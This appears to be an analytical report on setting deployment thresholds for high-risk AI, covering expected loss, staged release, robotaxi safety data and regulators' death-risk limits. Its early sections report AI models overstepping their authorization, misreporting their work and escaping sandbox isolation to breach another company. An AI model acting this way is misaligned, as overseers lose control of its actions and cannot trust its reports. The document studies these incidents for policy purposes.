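# Deployment thresholds for high-risk AI systems under uncertain and correlated risk

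## What a deployment decision weighs

A deployment threshold is a limit that determines, or helps determine, whether a developer may release an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Companies and regulators set such limits for systems that could do serious harm, for instance by helping a criminal attack a power grid or taking damaging actions that no user asked for. Risk managers call the choice a go/no-go decision, but besides releasing the system to everyone or withholding it, a developer can restrict what it does or who may use it, keep it for internal use, or wait. Work on the subject draws on decision theory, the safety rules of older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and a short record of decisions by AI companies.

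### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorization and on telling users what work it had done. Anews' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that OpenAI had planned an October launch and that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. In tests, however, it would proceed without asking permission and at times use outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Its accounts of what it had and had not done were also not always true.

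Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness", the habit of giving up when a task meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra did better on laziness than earlier models, as CBS News also reported. That improvement was probably related to the model's unauthorized actions, since a model that keeps trying when blocked has more chances to take them.

OpenAI published no numerical limit. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment (whether a system behaves as people intend) but did not say how often a model may exceed its authority and still pass. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also states its standard in words. A model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability cannot be deployed until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

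Outsiders also cannot easily compare GPT-6.1 Astra with the model that came next. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's model for the hardest projects. According to the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. The later fault may well have been milder, but without a published limit nobody outside the company can check. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the September decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether its own potentially dangerous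 product reaches the public.

### The options and what each costs

Full release brings the most benefit to the most people, but it also exposes the most people to whatever goes wrong. The other options reduce that exposure but also limit the benefit. OpenAI tried several of them within two months on GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it held back.

OpenAI first delayed the release of its Astra model. In early August, the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that the model did have those abilities, and Fortune (2026) noted that no earlier model planned for release had reached that level.

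OpenAI then chose a limited release. It launched the model on 3 September, but *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity functions at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. It also warns that the added safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Hindering defensive work is a real loss because the skills that help an attacker find a flaw also help the software's owner repair it.

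A model can do damage even if its developer keeps it for internal use. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, gained access to the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later judged from tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, so in that respect the internal setting was more dangerous. In a smaller incident on 20 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a research model in training got around its isolation through a weakness in DNS, the internet's address system, and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours.

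Waiting also deprives users of the improvement and defenders of the tool, and it may let rivals catch up. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarizes a November 2026 essay in which OpenAI reports that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI adds that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If they do not, a cautious developer may give up the benefits of its own system while the public faces similar dangers from someone else's.

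Withholding a system takes these drawbacks to their extreme, but it is hard to distinguish from delay when the developer gives no new date or condition for release. Anews wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay.

### Risk, expected loss and marginal risk

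Comparing such options requires a measure of risk, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. Under this definition, a model that can give instructions for a weapon carries little risk from that capability if nobody with the motive can get access to it. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. The definition doesn't include benefits, which decision-makers consider when they decide how much risk to accept.

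Expected loss combines likelihood and severity in one figure: multiply each possible harm by its probability, then add the results. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and losses L₁, L₂ and so on,

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

Suppose, with invented figures, that after a release there is a 1% chance per year of a cyberattack costing $1 billion and a 0.001% chance of one costing $500 billion. The smaller attack contributes $10 million and the larger one $5 million, so the expected loss is $15 million a year. A certain loss of $15 million a year has the same expected value, but many people would not consider the two equally bad. This is one reason to consider the likelihood and severity of each outcome as well as the total expected loss. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators' risk thresholds, at least those for deaths, more often consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity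 than of a single pair.

Not all of the $15 million is due to the release. Criminals attack computer systems already, some of them with AI. The risk that would exist without the release is the baseline risk, and what the release adds to it is the marginal risk. Much depends on which baseline one picks:

| Situation | Chance of the $1 billion attack | Chance of the $500 billion attack | Expected loss per year | Added by the release |
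|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the release | 1% | 0.001% | $15 million | – |
| No release, rivals' systems on sale | 0.8% | 0.0006% | $11 million | $4 million |
| No comparable AI systems at all | 0.2% | 0.0001% | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |

The marginal figure is three times as large in one comparison as in the other, although the model and the harms are the same in both. Koessler and colleagues ask whoever sets a limit to define the baseline clearly, but they leave open which baseline is right. They do say that marginal risk should be expressed in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Where AI creates a new danger, such as a system that escapes human control, there is no baseline to subtract, so the whole risk counts.

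In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). The baseline for judging a new model's risk therefore depends partly on what competitors have released. This is reasonable for a single decision, because holding back a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. Over a series of decisions, however, each release raises the baseline for the next, so the total risk can keep growing while each increase looks small. Koessler and colleagues see a more serious problem if companies also count systems that competitors have not yet released, since each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

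A deployment decision weighs expected loss against expected benefit. The break-even probability is the chance of harm at which releasing and not releasing the system have equal expected value. A developer that overestimates the danger or sets its limit too strictly may hold back a system that would have done more good than harm, while one that underestimates the danger may release a system it should have held back. Without better information, making one of these errors less common generally makes the other more common.

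### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Developers usually cannot measure expected loss with any confidence, so they often measure something easier and compare it with a limit set in advance. Koessler and colleagues distinguish limits on computing power, model capabilities and risk.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations) as posing "systemic risk" and places stricter duties on their providers. Training compute is easy to measure and forecast, but it is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that better algorithms may make small models dangerous, while a compute limit also catches large models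 that are harmless. Both the Forum and Koessler and colleagues think a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer study.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or refrain from release. For example, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra met this threshold, and OpenAI still released it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections it strengthened in response, including stricter isolation and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. Crossing the threshold thus raised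 the requirements for release but did not rule it out. The stated problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was instead how the model tended to behave, which a test of maximum ability does not measure.

The Frontier Model Forum found that capability thresholds are the most common type in company frameworks. They are easier to apply than risk estimates, but they leave out many of the factors that determine whether harm occurs, such as how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared.

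A risk threshold directly specifies the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. In United States aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. An AI equivalent might limit how many percentage points a release can add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Risk thresholds come closest to what the public has reason to care about, but they require estimates that nobody can yet make reliably, because there are few past incidents to learn from and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. A company whose release depends on such an estimate also has a motive to produce a low one.

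Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide. Someone must still make the hard estimate of how much risk a given level of capability poses, but can do so before a finished model and a launch date add to the pressure.

OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for what this report calls capability thresholds. In this report, "high-risk" describes any system that could do serious harm. The EU AI Act also uses the term for a legal class of AI systems with its own duties. That class is separate from the one for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Act does not define the boundaries of the high-risk class by likelihood and severity.

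### Dependence, uncertainty and reversibility

Two releases with the same expected loss can still call for different decisions, in part because harms and failures may be correlated. Events are independent if one happening doesn't change the probability of the other, and correlated if they tend to happen, or not happen, together. House fires in distant cities are nearly independent, while houses on the same flood plain tend to flood together. Copies of an AI model are like the houses on the flood plain, because every copy has the model's flaws.

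Correlation matters for safeguards too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a "defense in depth" that uses isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment once the public has access. These layers help most when they fail independently. Two checks that each miss one attack in a hundred together miss one in ten thousand if their failures are independent, but the second check adds nothing if the same attacks defeat both.

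Some probabilities are also better known than others. A roulette wheel has known odds, and an insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past cases. For a new AI model there may be no comparable record, and two competent experts may give estimates that differ a hundredfold. Decision theorists call this lack of known probabilities ambiguity. OpenAI faced ambiguity in August, when it said it could not rule out critical capabilities. It slowed down without being able to say how probable the danger was. People disagree about whether this common response to ambiguity is the right one.

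Finally, some deployment choices are easier to reverse than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it when problems appear, although this does not undo harm that has already happened. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, loses that power because anyone can keep a copy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason for postponing an open model in July 2025, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). Delay usually keeps more options open, since the developer can still release the model later. But delay can also have irreversible effects. If a hospital's network falls to an attack that the delayed model would have helped to prevent, a later release does not repair the damage.

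## Expected loss, delay and the break-even probability

### The break-even formula

Take a developer that must either release a system today or wait, and suppose for now that waiting brings no new information and no danger of its own. The system is either safe or flawed. Compared with waiting, releasing a safe system gains B and releasing a flawed one loses L. If the probability of a flaw is p, the expected value of release is

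(1 − p)B − pL

Waiting counts as zero, so release is the better choice whenever this expression is positive. It equals zero at the break-even probability:

p* = B/(B + L)

With invented figures of B = 10 and L = 100, the break-even probability p* is 10/110, or about 9.1%. If the developer puts the chance of a flaw at 5%, the expected value of release is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 units. At 15% it is −6.5, so the developer should hold the system back.

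The break-even probability p* depends only on the ratio of L, the loss from a false acceptance (releasing a flawed system), to B, the loss from a false rejection (holding back a safe one). If the two losses are equal, p* is 50%. If L is 100 times B, p* is 1/101, or about 1%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes the same rule in odds: deploy when the odds that the system is unsafe are no higher than one to the loss ratio. This form shows how strong the evidence from safety tests must be. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs test results that cut the odds a hundredfold. If the same regulator starts from a 5% chance of a flaw (odds of 1 to 19), the results need to cut the odds only about fivefold. Whether any test can cut the odds that much depends on how rare the harm is.

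The formula is only as accurate as the estimates of B and L. When L is much larger than B, p* is close to B/L, so anyone who underestimates L tenfold will set the threshold roughly ten times too high. The formula also requires a finite L, and people dispute whether human extinction would be a finite loss.

### When waiting is dangerous too

Waiting is rarely free of danger. Suppose the system helps defenders repair software, and that during the delay there is a 10% chance of an attack costing 20 units which the release would have prevented. The expected loss from waiting, W, is then 2 units. Release now only has to do better than −2, and the threshold becomes

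p* = (B + W)/(B + L)

With the earlier figures, the threshold rises from 9.1% to 12/110, or 10.9%. This assumes that even a flawed system would have stopped the attack. If only a safe system would have, W is an extra benefit of safe release, and the threshold is 12/112, or 10.7%.

A large W can determine whether to release, though a small one hardly matters. At W = 50, the first formula gives a threshold of 55%. Once W reaches L, the formula favors release however likely the flaw is, much as a dying patient might accept almost any experimental treatment. Developers who expect a rival to release an equally dangerous system anyway are in effect claiming that W is large, and whether they are right depends on what the rival would actually do.

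### The value of waiting to learn

So far we have assumed that the developer learns nothing by waiting. Now suppose a test would reveal the flaw if there is one, but running it delays the release and loses 2 of the 10 units of benefit. The table compares the options at p = 5%, assuming that the test never rejects a safe system and that the developer releases any system that passes.

| Choice | Value if safe (95%) | Average value if flawed (5%) | Expected value |
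|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Wait for a test that always finds the flaw | 8 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Wait for a test that finds the flaw half the time | 8 | −50 | 5.1 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 8 | −100 | 2.6 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for the perfect test beats immediate release by 3.1 units, even though the 5% chance of a flaw is well below the break-even probability of 9.1%. The 9.1% threshold applies when the only alternative is never releasing. If the developer can release later, releasing a safe system today gains only the 2 units that would be lost by waiting. Replacing B with 2 gives a threshold of 2/102, so the developer should skip the test only if the chance of a flaw is below about 2%.

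The same test can also be worth running on a system that looks too dangerous to release. At p = 15%, releasing immediately is worth −6.5, but testing first is worth 6.8.

The 3.1 units are the option value of waiting, which is what the developer gains by keeping the choice open until it knows more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, described it in 1974 for choices such as whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. They showed that a planner who only compares average outcomes will take the irreversible step too readily, even if the planner is not risk-averse, because the comparison leaves out what the planner could have learned first.

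The option value of a delay depends on learning something during it. The fourth row of the table shows that a delay without learning is worse than releasing at once. In this example, the test must catch at least 38% of flaws to be worth running, and an expected loss of more than 3.1 units during the delay would cancel the advantage of even the perfect test.

The choice between immediate release and testing first also depends on whether a release can be reversed. If the developer could withdraw a flawed system after losing 20 units instead of 100, immediate release would be worth 8.5, more than testing first. The two options break even at a loss of 38 units, and a developer is much less likely to keep its loss below that once it has published a model's weights.

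### The case for gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the most developed economic argument for adopting a new technology slowly. It models an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage they suffer is proportional to how productive the new technology has become.

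Society does not know at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it slightly less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability is 20%, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability that one is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected cost of being stuck with it in a disaster. Sectors should therefore switch in order of how much damage a disaster would do in them, starting with the least.

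Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors that have switched could not go back and that yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year against 2% for the old, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. The better technology should be adopted more slowly because faster growth increases the damage after a disaster and makes the benefits lost to a short delay smaller relative to those still to come.

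These timetables depend heavily on the starting point. In the example, the new technology has no advantage over the old one in the first year, so there is initially nothing to gain from switching. Under the model's formula, the first sector switches only after about 18 years in the slower-growth case and about 9 in the faster one. Faster growth therefore makes adoption start earlier but finish later. The figures illustrate the argument but are a poor guide to how many years AI adoption should take, and the paper stresses how uncertain its inputs are.

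Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that a company adopts too early when it bears only part of the damage depends less on the exact numbers. Under the break-even formula, a developer that would bear 20 of the 100 units of loss but collect the full benefit of 10 breaks even at a probability of 33% instead of 9.1%. They show that a tax equal to the expected damage a company imposes on others would correct the error, if regulators could set it sector by sector. Where regulators cannot, temporarily barring the technology from the sectors with the most potential for harm can still be better than leaving companies alone.

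### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this as a simplification because people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption, but they acknowledge that early use might also teach something. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans thinks the case for delay depends on this assumption. He calls it "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using the system.

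Some harms seem to be of this kind. A laboratory can check whether a chatbot writes students' essays, but not how schools, teachers and students will change their habits over several years. Gans makes the same point about social media algorithms, whose effects may look harmless at first and emerge only as many people change their behavior. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work by *Economic Policy*, the journal that published it, also lists misinformation and the replacement of workers.

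Gans's model has two periods. The planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first, and the chance of discovering a real harm equals the share of adoption, so full adoption is certain to reveal it. Suppose a safe system yields 10 units per period, a harmful one loses 100, and the planner values the second period at 90% of the first. If adoption is reversible, the planner can stop a harmful system after one period and keep a safe one for both. A safe system is then worth 19 units in total, and the break-even probability of harm rises from 10/110, or 9.1%, to 19/119, or 16%. (The January 2024 draft prints this threshold with a minus sign where the steps of the proof give a plus.) Between 9.1% and 16%, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether the system is harmful. If laboratory tests could reveal the harm instead, a planner in that range would wait.

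If adoption is irreversible, partial adoption can be the best choice. With the same figures, the planner should adopt fully only when the probability of harm is 5% or less. The best share of the economy to adopt the technology in the first period is about 58% when that probability is 8%, and about 44% when it is 10%. An optimistic planner therefore holds back somewhat, while a pessimistic planner who would otherwise have refused the technology tries it in part of the economy.

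The two papers disagree mainly about where the evidence comes from, and less about the logic of delay. Gans's argument is strong for harms that build up slowly and that society can correct, but much weaker for a harm that could do most of its damage before anyone reacts, because the case for experimenting depends on a limited loss in the first period. Gans mostly has slow, correctable harms in mind, and says the harms behind recent calls for regulation, such as job losses and misinformation, have precedents in earlier information technology.

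### When a staged release beats both extremes

A staged release gives the system to a small group first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. In the earlier example, with p = 5%, a laboratory test would not help if the flaw showed up only in use. The developer would then have to choose between releasing to everyone (worth 4.5), never releasing (worth 0) and running a pilot with 10% of users.

Assume first that the pilot always reveals the flaw and that damage is proportional to the number of users. A safe system then yields 8.2 units, because the pilot users lose nothing to the delay. A flawed system costs 10 units before the developer stops the pilot. The pilot's expected value is 7.3 units, well above that of the other two choices. With these figures, the pilot is the best choice when the chance of a flaw is between about 2% and 45%.

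The advantage disappears if either assumption fails badly enough. If the flaw can do its full damage even among a tenth of the users, for example by letting the system escape its developer's control or giving one user the means for a devastating attack, the pilot is worth only 2.8 units and full release is better. If the chance of detection is proportional to the pilot's size, as in Gans's model, the pilot finds the flaw only 10% of the time and is worth 3.2 units. To beat full release, it must find the flaw at least 38% of the time, well above its 10% share of users. Developers can try to achieve this by choosing users who will push the system hard and by monitoring them closely. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-6 Astra followed this pattern.

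A pilot can also justify its cost by preparing the organization that runs it. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, applies real-options theory, which values the right to invest later as an asset, to a company deciding whether to install AI. The company can deploy now, run a pilot or wait to see how good the next models are. Deployment earns money immediately but ties the company to a design that benefits only partly from later progress. A pilot earns nothing directly, but it builds skills that make later deployment more profitable.

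In one of Tewari's illustrative cases, the installed system captures 20% of future improvement, and the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If the system captures 80%, immediate deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Greater uncertainty about future models doesn't change the value of immediate deployment, but it raises the value of waiting and piloting because the company can still decline to deploy.

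Tewari's model covers the company's profit but not harm to others, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI. Still, the model's condition for a worthwhile pilot also applies to safety. The pilot must cost less than the expected value of the improvement it makes to the later decision. Tewari adds that a company should decide beforehand which observations will lead it to deploy and which will lead it to stop. Without such a rule, a staged release can easily continue to full release regardless of what the company observes.

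### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where this reasoning can be checked against a record. In *The Enemy of Good*, published by the RAND Corporation in 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing consumer sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

The comparison uses the model that Kalra and Groves (2017) describe in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. A user enters assumptions about how fast traffic grows, how quickly the new cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, whether owners can upgrade them, and how the safety of ordinary cars changes. The model then calculates yearly deaths with and without the new cars, but it does not predict any of the inputs.

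RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios examined. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles driven after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives in the United States. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers trust these cars more and they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives.

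In RAND's scenarios, early introduction always saved more lives in the long run, and it did so in the short run under nearly all conditions, according to the passage of the report that appears in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. We would expect this from the break-even rule. A car that is 10% safer than the driver it replaces has a positive expected value from the first day, although it will still kill people. Waiting could save more lives only if it brought a large enough improvement, and in these scenarios the cars improve mainly by driving. This is the learning by doing that Gans describes, modelled a decade before there were large robotaxi fleets to test it. Waiting could have been roughly as good if the cars had improved rapidly without widespread use, but the researchers thought this implausible.

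### What the robotaxi record adds

Companies introduced self-driving cars in stages, as taxis in selected cities, rather than putting them on general sale in 2020. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, has the largest American record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the company's rate as 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% below the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

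Waymo calculates these figures itself and has to estimate part of the human benchmark. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company takes human crashes from police reports and applies a 32% correction because drivers do not report every minor injury. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be roughly three-quarters lower than the human rate. A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only city streets. Waymo also has too few miles to analyze fatal crashes separately, because human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance at the national average.

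Outside researchers have found a similar advantage. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, published a study of 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Clubic reports that it found 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, although Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher. Waymo's own paper on 56.7 million miles, which Waymo says the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted, reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. The figure for the full 271.3 million miles is 93%, so this advantage has not shrunk as the service has grown.

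According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), critics object to the baseline because the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that the comparison may largely show how well automatic emergency braking works. The objection matters for the choice between robotaxis and new ordinary cars with the same braking technology, but it matters less to a pedestrian, who encounters the mix of cars and drivers already on the road.

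The record supports RAND's conclusion that waiting for perfection would have been a mistake, but it weakens one of the reasons for it. Waymo achieved its low injury rate while driving a total of less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. At least on the streets where it operates, a small, closely watched fleet was enough to produce very safe cars, without mass deployment of cars barely safer than human drivers. The other reason still stands, because most of the possible benefit goes unrealized every year that human drivers cover nearly all the miles.

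### Early crashes and public trust

An early release might also lead to more deaths by turning the public against the technology. Groves warned in 2017 that if people were not ready for the first deaths, "the whole technology would get put on ice for 20 years" (quoted in Transport Topics, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*). Kalra told RAND that a backlash could cause the greatest loss of life, and that the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

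That considerably qualifies the headline result, and it came from judgment rather than from the model. None of the model's listed inputs represents a crash that changes public opinion, so a user can only imitate one by entering a slower spread of the cars.

RAND's two scenarios still allow a rough estimate of how likely a backlash would have to be for waiting to be the better policy. In the worst case, a backlash ends the technology for good before the cars have saved anyone. Early introduction would then save 1.1 million lives without a backlash and none with one, while waiting would save 580,000. Early introduction is therefore better unless the chance of a backlash exceeds about 47%. A 20-year halt would be less damaging than a permanent one, since it would leave the country roughly where the waiting policy begins.

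A shorter delay is easier to justify. If the difference between the two scenarios is spread evenly over 20 years, each year of waiting means about 26,000 more deaths, while each percentage point of risk that the technology is lost for good adds 11,000 expected deaths. An extra year of testing would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered that risk by more than about 2.4 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much a year of testing affects public trust, so the case for Kalra's middle threshold is plausible but unproven.

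So far the staged approach has limited the damage from mistakes. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. It could do this without closing the rest of its business. Several of the largest American cities remain reluctant to admit the cars, but their officials cite disrupted traffic and lost driving jobs, Infobae reports.

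## How regulators set an acceptable probability of death

The break-even formula requires a figure for the loss, and many people are reluctant to put a figure on a human life. Regulators of older dangerous industries have mostly set a limit on the probability of death instead. According to Koessler and colleagues, they choose the limit in three main ways: looking at risks that people already accept, copying limits from other industries, or weighing costs against benefits.

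### Risks that people already accept

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to infer from accident statistics how much risk society accepts. He compared the death rate with the estimated benefit in dollars for activities such as driving, flying and using electric power. Economists call this method revealed preference because it uses what people do as evidence of what they want.

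Starr concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as the risks others impose on it. In the data, acceptable risk also appeared to rise with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

These figures depend heavily on how the curves are fitted and how the benefits are estimated. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for imposed ones, but the second curve was based on only three activities. The two curves cross, so no single ratio separates voluntary from imposed risk. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, while Otway and Cohen used a different method and valued it at no more than about $100.

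Otway and Cohen still thought it likely that people accept more risk when they have some control over it. They objected to Starr's factor of 1,000, which he had presented with caveats that later writers often dropped. Brian Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories still repeat the factor as guidance in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey of risk limits around the world.

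A deeper problem is that people can live with a risk they have not consented to. Accident statistics record how dangerous an activity was, but not how dangerous people believed it to be or what alternatives they had. Starr used miners' wages as evidence that people trade safety for money. But Otway and Cohen found that smaller coal mines generally paid less than larger ones, despite having higher accident rates. Miners in the smaller mines seem more likely to have lacked alternatives than to have traded safety for money.

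Some official limits have the same weakness. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the most that workers should normally face. The consultancy Risktec says HSE first used this figure because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already ran.

### Limits copied from other industries

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have taken their limits from elsewhere, which may be why so many cap an individual's probability of death at one in a million per year. Copying is quick, and it helps a government treat similar dangers alike. But agreement among regulators who copied one another is weak evidence that the number is right.

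A limit may also suit the industry it was set for better than it suits others. HSE developed its approach for nuclear power and then extended it to other major industrial risks, but it did not apply precisely the same limits everywhere, because people may accept some hazards more readily than others. A regulator who copies a limit from another industry for AI would have to show that the benefits, the people exposed and the means of control are similar enough in both.

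### Cost-benefit analysis and the value of a statistical life

The third method measures deaths and benefits in the same unit. Economists usually do this with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction.

Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from a hazard this year, and that each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death:

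value of a statistical life = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

United States federal agencies use values of roughly this size. The calculation makes sense only for small changes in risk. The figure is not the price of a particular person's life, since few people would accept $10 million for certain death.

Dividing the benefit of an activity by the value of a statistical life gives a break-even probability of death. If that value is $10 million and a factory brings each of its neighbors $200 a year in lower prices and taxes, the break-even yearly risk is 200/10,000,000, or 1 in 50,000. The same calculation can express existing limits in dollars. A yearly risk of one in a million equals an expected loss of $10 per person, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 equals a loss of $1,000.

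Economists estimate these values from surveys or from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Wage studies are another form of revealed preference, so they raise the same doubts about consent as the case of Starr's miners. Poorer people are willing to pay less for the same safety, so a regulator who used a separate figure for each group would protect the poor less. People also typically fear some causes of premature death considerably more than others, according to HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits*.

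Few regulators have derived their limits from a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The survey for the Federal Railroad Administration advises against doing so for rail shipments of natural gas, partly because a change in economic conditions could make a previously approved activity unacceptable.

International shipping is an exception, though its regulators copied part of their method from aviation. Koessler and colleagues describe how the regulators took aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied it to ships. If airlines earned $1 billion for every death, regulators would accept ten deaths a year in a shipping sector with annual revenue of $10 billion. Revenue would be a poor measure of benefit for AI, since much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company whose model helped make it.

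### The main limits

The British figures below come from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The launch limits come from *Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, as it stood in August 2026.

| Setting | Limit | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, United States | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | Koessler and colleagues |
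| Workers, Britain | 1 in 1,000 per year | Death of an individual | HSE |
| Public, Britain | 1 in 10,000 per year | Death of an individual | HSE |
| Workers and public, Britain | 1 in 1 million per year | Death of an individual; lower risks are "broadly acceptable" | HSE |
| Major industrial site, Britain | 1 in 5,000 per year | One accident that kills 50 people or more | HSE |
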